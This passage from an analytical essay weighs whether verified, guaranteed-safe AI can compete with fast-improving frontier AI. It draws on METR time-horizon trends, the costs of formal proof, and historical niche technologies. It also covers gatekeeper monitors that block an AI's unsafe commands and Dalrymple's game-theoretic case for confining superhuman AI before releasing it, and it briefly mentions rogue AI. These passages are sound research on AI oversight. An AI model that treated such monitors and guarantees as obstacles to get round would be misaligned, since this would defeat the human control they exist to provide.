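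The table gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of niche could matter. It divides the 7.5 years that remained with instant proof among the four other parts of maturation. All the figures are guesses, and the last two columns include every kind of help described above.

| Part of maturation | No help from AI or monitoring | Infrastructure niche, with help | Software niche, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
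| Specification | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| World model | 1.5 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Certification | 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Operators | 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Total | 7.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

By these guesses, maturing in software rather than infrastructure saves as much time as AI and monitoring together save within infrastructure. But a company that matures its tools on Firecracker gains little practice in modelling storms or persuading rail regulators. When it moves on to power grids, it will have excellent proof tools and reusable software specifications, but it will still need most of the time estimated in the infrastructure column.

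## How large the gap would be when verified AI matures

By the rough estimates so far, verified AI is two and a half years from routine use in a software niche and five years from routine use in infrastructure, even if proof becomes instant. The size of the gap by then depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how much of that progress a verified product can adopt in the meantime.

### The pace of the frontier

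METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measure. It gives AI agents and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's success rate still varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

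*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding longer tasks, METR (2026) found roughly the same doubling time for the whole period, but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. The calculations below use a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth in a year, from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

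The newest horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR warns that its task suite, as of May 2026, can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released only two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

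A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A second measure gives a similar pace. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. The rise in the index therefore corresponds to almost three doublings a year, or one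 about every four months. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rate many of the same models on tasks that a computer can mark.

The frontier may also be accelerating. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models help with it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check their conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

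Progress is weaker where success depends on judgment. In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at activities outside software, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely between activities.

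Premise 2 is true, at least for work that a computer can grade, which includes much of the software work where a verified product would compete. It is less clearly true of planning a grid's next ten years.

### Buyers who need reliability

Few businesses would install a system that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 80 per cent horizon is about four hours and the 50 per cent horizon is at least 16. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so a buyer who insists on 80 per cent must wait a roughly fixed time after the 50 per cent horizon reaches a given length. Going from four hours to 16 takes two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace.

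Buyers who need higher reliability are further behind the frontier. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve it fits to its results allows a rough guess, though. On that curve, the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, and Mythos Preview's odds are about 4 to 1 at four hours and 1 to 1 at 16. If the odds stay inversely proportional to length, they reach 99 to 1 for a task of about ten minutes and 999 to 1 for a task of just under a minute. That 99.9 per cent horizon is ten doublings below 16 hours, or 40 months at the recent pace. A buyer who needs 99.9 per cent reliability would get from Mythos Preview roughly what a buyer content with 50 per cent could get more than three years earlier. This extends the curve far beyond the data, but it suggests that the AI a grid operator can use is years behind the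 frontier as measured at 50 per cent reliability.

AI agents are less reliable on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for researchers' ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. He says that estimates of this task length based on benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and that the discrepancy is growing.

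A proof wouldn't make the AI succeed more often. A gatekeeper that blocks a bad command prevents damage but doesn't supply a good command. Verified AI is most valuable where a failure does far more harm than a missing answer, as it does for a grid operator but not for most people who use AI to write emails.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The lag is how long ago frontier AI could first do what verified AI can do now. The capability ratio is the frontier's time horizon divided by that of verified AI. The value share is what a buyer gains from verified AI as a fraction of what they would gain from the best unverified AI. The Safeguarded AI programme used a similar share to state how much loss it would accept.

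These can move in different directions. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI system can do every task no longer than its horizon. The frontier's horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, while verified AI's horizon is two hours. A buyer gets half of the possible value from tasks that take a person up to two hours, and the other half from tasks that take between two and eight hours.

| Situation | Frontier horizon | Verified horizon | Lag | Ratio | Value share |
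|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 hours | 2 hours | 12 months | 8 | 50% |
| In a year, verified AI improves eightfold | 128 hours | 16 hours | 12 months | 8 | 100% |
| In a year, verified AI improves fourfold | 128 hours | 8 hours | 16 months | 16 | 100% |
| In a year, verified AI stands still | 128 hours | 2 hours | 24 months | 64 | 50% |

While verified AI improves fourfold, it falls further behind the frontier by both technical measures. This buyer still loses nothing by choosing it, because none of their tasks is longer than eight hours and they have no use for the extra 120 hours of task length that the frontier can handle.

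Another buyer could have the opposite experience. If a drug company's only valuable task takes 100 hours, neither system is any use to it today. In a year the frontier can do the task and verified AI can't, even if the lag and the ratio between them haven't changed. By choosing the verified product, the company would then lose all the value of having AI do the task.

### A simple model of the lag

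If verified AI lags frontier AI by L months and the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as verified AI's. A constant lag therefore gives a constant ratio, however far both systems advance.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | about 5,000 |
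| 10 years | about 145,000 | about 1 billion | about 2 trillion |

The ratio stays constant only as long as d does. If the frontier's horizon started doubling every two months, a one-year lag would mean a ratio of 64 instead of 8. The ratio would grow even if developers of verified AI kept working as fast as before.

Premise 3 is that the gap will be large and growing, but whether it grows depends on how fast verified AI improves. If verified AI doesn't improve, L grows by a year every year. If its horizon doubles every eight months while the frontier's doubles every four, L grows by six months a year. To stop L from growing, verified AI only has to improve as fast as the frontier. Reducing L to zero is much harder. Even if verified AI's horizon doubled every three months and the frontier's every four, a two-year lag would take six years to close. The beachhead plan may only need L to stop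 growing, because customers who value a guarantee might accept a product that is permanently somewhat behind.

A product can take five years to mature and still contain a model that is six months old, so the original objection is also wrong to treat maturation time as the lag. If the developers choose a model at the start and prove properties of that particular network, the model is five years old when the product matures, and the ratio is about 33,000. Suppose they instead build a monitor or a proof checker that works with any model, and install a new model every year after six months of integration and approval. The model in use is then between six and 18 months old, and the ratio moves between about 3 and 23. The developers can narrow that range by speeding up approval, without waiting for a breakthrough in verification.

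The Safeguarded AI programme made a similar choice in 2025. Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's verification tools. But every frontier model of the previous year had done better than he predicted, and he expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive without its help. ARIA cancelled the selection of the team shortly before applications closed, and he turned to building tools that frontier models could use. A specialised model would probably have fallen behind while the team was still building it.

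Even that design can't reduce the lag on tasks that nobody knows how to specify. A verified system doesn't do those tasks at all, so L is undefined for them and the ratio calculated for other tasks is misleading.

The last row of the table isn't a forecast, because the trend would have to slow or the measure would become meaningless long before reaching those values. Multiplying a 12-hour horizon by a billion gives 12 billion hours, or six million years of work at 2,000 hours a year. METR counts something as one long task only if people can't simply split it into independent pieces, and nobody has ever done such a task anywhere near that long. The row also ranges from 145,000 to two trillion, so the calculation can't be used to predict much about ten years from now.

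For long delays, it is more useful to measure the gap by what the buyer would gain from the more capable system. If a controller already runs a substation within one per cent of the best possible cost, a system a billion times more capable can save the operator at most another one per cent. A buyer with unlimited uses for intelligence, such as a research laboratory, would lose a great deal by using the less capable system.

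### A lagging product that people use

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been behind the best closed models for years. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open-weight developers have roughly kept pace without catching up. Their models are further behind in some fields, by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

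At 14 or 15 points a year, the frontier should take more than six months to gain 8 points, so the two averages don't quite match. Part of the mismatch probably comes from how the lag is counted. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) dates it from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. Closed models improve in jumps, so that first model often scores well above the open one. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead, so the gap in points grew by about a quarter while the lag grew by three days.

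These models have become useful despite being behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that "no one actually used" the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a sensation in January 2025. They consider this summer's open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks on which Anthropic built more than $65 billion of annual recurring revenue. The lag had barely changed, but the models had become good enough for the work, as verified AI did for the first buyer in the example.

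The same gap can be decisive on other work. Epoch compares the average 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. METR asked both models, among others, to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 made no improvement that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 cut training time by about one per cent. METR estimates that a one per cent cut costs about $2,500 when people do the work. It also calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent is better value than a person, and its estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300. Because this measure is in dollars, it is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a time horizon is.

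Open-weight models are good evidence that a product can be worth using without matching the frontier, but they are an imperfect comparison for verified AI. They lag by four months, and most verified products will probably lag by much more at first. They also compete for the same general work as closed models, while verified AI has to wait until somebody writes a specification.

### Writing code and proving it

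The gap could grow quickly if verified AI had to prove everything that other AI systems write without proof. AI systems can already write large programs alone. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The copy must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests that the model never sees. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and cryptographic software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest ones would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

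One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks it would take a person two to 17 weeks. The original code may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the result, although they also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56 per cent, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

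At the seL4 team's rate of about 900 lines per person-year, verifying 16,000 lines would take nearly 18 person-years. AI that made proof 100 times faster would reduce that to about nine weeks, which is still more than 100 times as long as Opus 4.7 took to write the program. An agent that kept up the gotree pace for a year would produce about ten million lines for less than $160,000. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take about 11,000 person-years. This comparison is unfavorable to verification, since a kernel is unusually difficult to verify and several AI provers could work at once. But the difference is so large that full proofs of big programs will probably fall further behind for some time, even if proof gets much faster.

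When an existing program is rewritten, the old version can serve as the specification for verification, so nobody has to decide again what gotree should do. A prover would have to show that the old and new versions always behave alike, whereas MirrorCode checks this only on its tests. A rewrite proved equivalent in this way would also have the old program's bugs.

Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how software companies proceed without such a proof. It had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, excluding comments. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it in Rust. He couldn't justify a year without improvements for users, so he set aside a week to test whether a new Claude model could do the rewrite.

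In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code was running on the Rust version by 17 June 2026. Sumner reports that it started 10 per cent faster on Linux but that "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code in July. Verifying half a million lines of code at seL4's rate would have taken almost 600 person-years. Anthropic shipped the port without that verification, and few customers would have paid to wait for it in a tool like this.

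Verified products can avoid this race by proving only the parts that safety depends on, as the HACMS researchers did. If an AI system rewrites the unverified part every week, nobody has to redo the proof of the kernel that isolates it, as long as the kernel and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

Cheap rewriting can even help verification. Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rules out many memory errors that Zig allows, at least in code that doesn't switch the checks off. That guarantee is much weaker than a full proof, but getting it was too expensive for Bun until AI could do the rewriting.

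## What happened to other niche technologies whose rivals kept improving

Premise 4 is that a technology far behind its rival cannot leave its niche. Nobody has sold enough verified AI to test this directly, but many other technologies have started in small markets while a stronger rival kept improving. Some later took most of the rival's customers, while others are still in their niche decades later.

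### When the rival's lead stops mattering

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed the best-known account of how a weaker product wins by studying disk drive makers. The established firms sold large drives for large computers, while new firms sold smaller drives, which held less, to makers of desktop machines. Owners of larger computers had no use for the small drives at first, but switched once the drives held enough, because they were also cheaper and more reliable. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, attribute this to a pattern they see in many industries, in which technology improves faster than customers' needs grow.

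Suppose a newcomer's product offers a tenth of what a buyer needs and improves by 50 per cent a year. The incumbent's product meets the need exactly and doubles in performance every year. If the need stays the same, the newcomer meets it after 5.7 years. By then the incumbent's product is about 51 times as good as the newcomer's, up from ten times at the start, but both meet the buyer's need. The incumbent's rate of improvement doesn't affect the date, but growth in the buyer's needs delays it. If they grow by 20 per cent a year, the newcomer takes 10.3 years, and if they grow by 50 per cent, it never meets them.

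Christensen called this process disruption, and it can be slow. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) reports that the steelmaker Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steel firms, while Compaq, which made personal computers, caught up with the minicomputer maker DEC in 12. The paper attributes the difference to how quickly the underlying technology improved.

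Disruption theory may not cover the beachhead plan. A disruptive product starts with customers at the cheap end of a market or with people who previously bought nothing. Christensen and his co-authors exclude Tesla because it started with expensive cars, and established firms fight for rich customers. They predicted that a larger carmaker would buy Tesla or that it would face a long battle for significance. Tesla has since sold more than a million cars a year. Grid operators resemble Tesla's early customers because they are demanding and can pay. But operators who currently refuse to install AI also fit the theory's second group, people who buy nothing, like the small organisations that used carbon paper until someone made a cheap photocopier.

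A maker of verified AI has time to improve its product if frontier developers see grid operators as too small a market. If they want those customers too, Christensen's theory predicts that the newcomer will struggle. In his disk-drive study, only 6 per cent of entrants succeeded when they competed with established firms by offering those firms' existing customers a better product.

### How often the theory fits

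In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on 77 examples from two of his books. They asked at least one expert on each industry whether four elements of the theory had been present. To avoid leading the experts, they didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview.

| Element of the theory | Share of cases where experts found it missing |
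|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 31% |
| Incumbents offered more than customers needed | 78% |
| Incumbents could have responded | 39% |
| Incumbents floundered | 38% |

Only seven of the 77 cases had all four. The most serious problem for applying the theory to AI is that in most of the cases, incumbents had not improved their products beyond what customers could use, partly because customers find new uses for a better product. When local computer networks became faster, for example, people found ways to use the extra speed.

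The same figures show that newcomers can also win without that condition. Incumbents had overshot their customers' needs in only 17 cases but floundered in 48, so at least 31 of them got into trouble while their customers still wanted more. King and Baatartogtokh found other causes, neither of which obviously helps verified AI. Sometimes the economics of large-scale production changed, as when railways let a few big meatpackers undersell local butchers. Sometimes there were far more new firms than old ones, so one of the new firms was likely to find the best business model.

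The experts may have misjudged individual cases, and in a published follow-up by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman (2016), two of the three dispute the conclusions. The share of cases in which incumbents floundered, 62 per cent, also cannot serve as a success rate, because Christensen and his co-author chose all 77 cases as examples of disruption, and technologies that never left their niche had little chance of being included.

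### Solar cells

Solar cells began with a very narrow market. In 1956 they cost $1,865 per watt in 2019 prices, according to Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* At that price, a modern rooftop panel would have cost almost $600,000. The cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard 1. Satellite builders needed power where no cable could reach, and they cared much more about performance than price.

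By 1976 the price of solar panels had fallen to $106 per watt. That was still far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but worth paying to power lighthouses and remote railway crossings and to refrigerate vaccines. According to University College Cork's *Why has the cost of renewable energy fallen so much*, oil companies, including Exxon, were early customers because they had offshore rigs to power. Growth was slow for a long time. IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* gives world output as 1.2 terawatt-hours in 2000, 42 years after Vanguard 1, and 333.1 terawatt-hours in 2016.

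The price of solar panels fell because manufacturers learned from making more cells. It fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total capacity ever installed. At that rate, cutting the price to a tenth takes about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as much installed capacity. Satellites and lighthouses could never have provided enough demand for that. Governments created the demand by subsidising solar power or requiring its use for many years before it could compete. By 2019 panels cost $0.38 per watt.

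Solar power's main rival, coal, hardly got cheaper while solar improved. Between 2009 and 2019, the break-even price of power from a new solar plant fell by 89 per cent, from $359 to about $40 per megawatt-hour, while the price for a new coal plant fell from $111 to $109. Coal plants were already fairly close to their practical limits of efficiency, and fuel made up about 40 per cent of their cost. If coal power had also become 89 per cent cheaper, it would have cost about $12 per megawatt-hour in 2019, and solar would still have been more than three times as expensive.

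Solar kept its lead even after its costs began to fall more slowly. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts new solar power at $44 per megawatt-hour and reports that more than 90 per cent of new large renewable projects undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. These prices leave out some of the costs of supplying power at night, though batteries are now reducing those costs. Solar cells took more than half a century to leave their niche, with the help of public money and a rival whose price barely changed.

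### Gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor, like silicon, but electrons move through it about six times as readily, so engineers can make very fast transistors from it. Makers of radar and satellite equipment paid for that speed, and in the 1980s it seemed reasonable to expect that the fastest computers would use gallium arsenide too.

Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, bet his company on gallium arsenide chips. His Cray-2 of 1985 used silicon chips and ran at 244 megahertz, or 244 million basic steps a second. The Cray-3 used gallium arsenide and ran at 474 megahertz. It fell behind schedule, and the intended first customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cancelled its order in 1991. Cray delivered only one machine, to an atmospheric research centre in Colorado in 1993, and the company went bankrupt in 1995.

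Digital Equipment's first processor in a new silicon family ran at 150 megahertz in 1992, and by 1996 the company was selling a single-chip processor from the same family that ran at 500 megahertz. Clock speed is only a rough guide to a computer's performance, but Cray had chosen the new material to increase it. At Digital's pace, silicon doubled its clock speed in a little over two years, so a material that was always twice as fast gave its users a lead of about that long. They lost the lead if they took longer than that to master the material.

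Gallium arsenide did take longer. Silicon reacts with oxygen to form a good insulating layer, which makes complicated chips much easier to build, and gallium arsenide has no equally useful oxide. Silicon's makers also had far more money to solve problems, because they sold chips for nearly every computer in the world while gallium arsenide's makers relied on small orders. Experience in the niche was of limited help too, because a radio amplifier needs few transistors, and a firm that can make excellent ones may still be unable to put millions of them on a chip.

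The niche survived and grew. Mobile phones have used gallium arsenide amplifiers to transmit their signals since the 1990s, and CD players used lasers based on the same material. Silicon's rapid progress was no great threat in these uses because it came from shrinking transistors. Smaller transistors cope badly with the voltages that a powerful amplifier needs, and silicon emits almost no light at any transistor size.

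Ultrasound had a similar history. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that it would disrupt X-ray imaging, but X-ray scanners improved and magnetic resonance imaging arrived. By 2015 hospitals used ultrasound mainly for specialised purposes such as prenatal care. The head of imaging at a large American hospital told King and Baatartogtokh that there was "no chance" of ultrasound displacing its rivals in the foreseeable future.

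### Flash memory

Flash memory stores data on silicon chips and keeps it when the power is off. It is the most relevant of these cases because its rival, the hard disk, was improving very quickly. The price of hard-disk storage fell by about 5 per cent a quarter for more than twenty years, according to a passage from Christensen's 1997 book quoted on the website book excerptise. At that rate, the price falls to about one-sixtieth of its starting level in twenty years.

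Flash memory started in mobile phones, heart monitors, modems and industrial robots. Disks were too big, fragile and power-hungry for these devices, whereas flash had no moving parts and used less than a twentieth of the power. Sales of flash chips for such uses grew from nothing in 1987 to $1.3 billion in 1994. But flash was far too expensive for ordinary computers. In 1995 a basic notebook needed about 350 megabytes of storage, and that much flash cost around fifty times as much as a disk.

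Disks improved rapidly, but even the best manufacturers could not make a drive for much less than $120, because every drive needed a motor, a casing and other parts. They reduced the price per megabyte by fitting more megabytes into a drive that still cost about $120 to make. A buyer who needed only a few megabytes still had to pay for all the parts.

Flash had no such minimum, so it was cheaper for any device that needed little enough storage. The 1995 figures imply that flash cost roughly $17 per megabyte, so $120 bought about 7 megabytes. Industry experts expected a 40-megabyte flash card to cost about the same as a disk by 1997, which implies $3 per megabyte. At 3 cents per megabyte, flash would match the disk's price at 4 gigabytes. As flash became cheaper, it could therefore become the cheaper choice for devices that needed more and more storage, even if the price per megabyte of disks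 was falling just as fast.

Flash memory replaced the hard disk in one of Apple's portable music players while it still offered less storage for the same price. In early 2005 the $249 iPod mini had a tiny hard disk that held 6 gigabytes. That September Apple replaced it with the iPod nano, which cost the same but had only 4 gigabytes of flash. The nano was a great success. It held about a thousand songs, was much thinner than the mini, and could survive a fall.

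Laptops need much more storage, so flash had to become cheaper relative to disks before it could compete there. Consumer flash drives cost about fifty times as much per gigabyte as disks in 1995, but less than ten times as much by the late 2010s. By then most new laptops used them because they started faster and used less power. Disks are still cheaper per gigabyte, so data centres buy them for data they rarely need, but disks have lost most of the uses where other qualities matter more.

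Even Christensen found it hard to tell in advance which technology would win. He and Joseph Bower warned firms that a new 1.8-inch disk would displace the 2.5-inch format. By 2015, nobody made 1.8-inch disks, and the 2.5-inch format was still in use. By then, flash had taken much of the market for storage in small devices.

### Four differences between the cases

These three cases suggest four things that could determine whether verified AI leaves its niche. They cannot show how often niche technologies succeed, because they were picked for their contrasts and may not be representative.

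| | Solar cells | Gallium arsenide | Flash memory | Verified AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement compared with the rival | Much faster | Slower in computing | Faster on price | Slower for proofs about networks, possibly equal behind a gatekeeper |
| Did buyers' needs level off? | Mostly | Not in computing | Yes, in small devices | Varies by market |
| Did learning in the niche carry over? | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes for proof tools, much less for world models |
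| Could the newcomer use the rival's progress? | No | Only partly | Little | Yes, with a gatekeeper |

Like solar power, verified AI needs first customers for whom an expensive product is still the best one available. But solar competed with coal power, whose price stayed flat, while verified AI competes with frontier AI, which is improving about as quickly as any technology ever has. Solar power also had a wider range of uses. Because electricity is the same whoever generates it, solar power could go into the existing grid and run any appliance once it was cheap enough, whereas a verified product can do only the tasks for which somebody has written a specification.

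Solar manufacturers learned how to make panels for power stations partly by making them for lighthouses. Verified AI benefits less from this kind of learning, because building a world model of a power grid teaches developers little about modeling a hospital. But it also needs less of it, because proofs are becoming cheaper to produce mainly through progress in frontier AI, regardless of how many verified controllers are sold. Early solar firms lacked this advantage and could reduce the price of panels only by selling more of them or doing more research.

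The comparison with gallium arsenide is the most worrying, and it closely fits one approach to verified AI, proving properties of the network itself. Developers who take this approach are in a position like Cray's. They need special, smaller networks, while rivals with far more money are quickly improving what most buyers want. By the time such a network is ready, ordinary ones may be so much better that the guarantee doesn't make up the difference. The niche could still last, as gallium arsenide's did in radio amplifiers, provided that frontier models, as they grow more capable, don't also become reliable enough to satisfy buyers without proof.

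The comparison no longer holds for a gatekeeper, because the maker of a verified controller can install a new frontier model and keep the same monitor. Cray could not put silicon's latest processors inside the Cray-3 and keep the speed of gallium arsenide. Flash had a modest version of the gatekeeper's advantage. Flash cards used the same standard connection as disk drives, so in principle a computer could treat a flash card as a disk. But flash never benefited from better magnetic recording. None of the three technologies could use most of its rival's progress, so they offer little evidence about a newcomer that can.

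Credit scoring, one of King and Baatartogtokh's cases, is a better comparison for that design. Banks adopted this technology, in which a formula estimates whether a borrower will repay, rather than being driven out of lending to businesses by it. Christensen and his co-authors make a similar point about the internet, which threatened shops but helped catalogue retailers do what they already did. Frontier developers could likewise adopt verification by adding a gatekeeper to a model they already sell, and Google DeepMind's work on Signal suggests that at least one of them could do it well. A start-up selling gatekeepers might then lose most of its market, but this would be a good outcome for people who mainly want AI to be safe, as long as the frontier developer's guarantees were as strong as the start-up's.

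iPod nano buyers accepted less storage in exchange for qualities they could see and feel every day. Customers might be less willing to give up performance for a guarantee, because a verified controller and an unverified one look the same until something goes wrong, and most customers will never see the failure that the proof prevented. A frontier developer could therefore weaken the guarantee to gain a little performance, and few customers outside the niche would be able to tell.

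## The delay and loss of value that the Safeguarded AI programme thought tolerable

In the 2024 thesis that launched ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple argued that rival developers could reasonably agree to rely on verified AI if making unconstrained AI safe to release took less than 15 years, and if verified AI delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. This is the fullest attempt so far to quantify the delay and loss of value that guaranteed-safe AI could survive.

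### A bargain between rivals

Dalrymple's limits apply to an agreement rather than a market. He imagined the leading players in AI promising to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees for a limited number of years. They would use those years to make society harder for a rogue AI to attack, and then release unconstrained AI agents. Under this plan, verified AI never has to catch up with the frontier, as long as it is useful enough, and finishes its job soon enough, to make waiting better than racing.

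In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple gave examples of that defensive work, such as software without exploitable bugs and monitors that check the air on passenger planes for new pathogens. He also argued that some value has to arrive early. If AI offered 10 per cent growth in GDP, nobody would agree to give it all up, he said, but an agreement might become viable if people could still use AI for the 15 per cent of the economy whose problems they can define formally. He accepted that verified AI could not replace a remote worker who does a bit of everything.

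He hoped for a first demonstration around 2028, in a few fields, with each application worth about £1 billion a year. If unconstrained AI raised Britain's output by 10 per cent, or roughly £300 billion a year, 5 per cent of that gain would be £15 billion, and verified AI would need about fifteen such applications to match it. If unconstrained AI doubled Britain's output, verified AI would need 150 to match the same share.

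### How much value the agreement keeps

In an appendix, Dalrymple works out what the players give up by waiting. They restrict themselves for T years, during which they still get a share a0 of unconstrained AI's value. This is the value share from the earlier comparison of gaps, applied to the whole economy. Delaying a benefit by a year multiplies its value by the discount factor g. Dalrymple sets g at 1/1.0533, because the main American interest rate was 5.33 per cent when he wrote, so £100 next year is worth about £95 today.

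With that discount factor, the first ten years account for 40.5 per cent of the value of all future years, and everything after them accounts for 59.5 per cent. If the players get 16.9 per cent of the value for ten years, they keep 16.9 per cent of the 40.5, which is 6.8 points. They lose nothing after that, so they keep all of the remaining 59.5. The total is 66 per cent. In general, the overall share they keep is

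a = a0(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

Dalrymple marked three cases on a chart. He thought that people in 2024 expected guaranteed-safe AI to need 30 years and to deliver 3 per cent of the value in the meantime, which gives an overall share of 23 per cent. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them to expect 13 years and 6 per cent, which gives 54 per cent overall. He suggested that the actual figures after a successful programme would be ten years and 16.9 per cent.

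### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Whether two rivals would accept such a deal depends on what each could gain by breaking it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices in which no player can benefit by changing only their own. An agreement that is also an equilibrium needs no outside enforcement, since each side has reason to keep it as long as the other does.

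Dalrymple gives two players a choice between the safe path and the mainstream one, which means racing to build unconstrained AI. His main assumptions are:

- Winning the race without an accident is worth 1, losing it to a mainstream rival is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone.
- Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending in an accident, and the safe path has a 0.6 per cent chance.
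- A player on the safe path has only a 5 per cent chance of beating a rival who races.
- If the safe path wins, the loser gets at least 99 per cent as much as the winner, because the safe players intend to share the benefits.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average prize is 0.55, and the 50 per cent risk of an accident halves that to about 0.28. If both could take the ten-year safe path instead, each would get 0.66. A player who raced while the other held back would nearly always win but would still face the accident risk, and would get 0.51. The player who held back would get 0.08.

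So a player should hold back if it expects the other to hold back, because 0.66 is more than 0.51, and race if it expects the other to race, because 0.28 is more than 0.08. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares.

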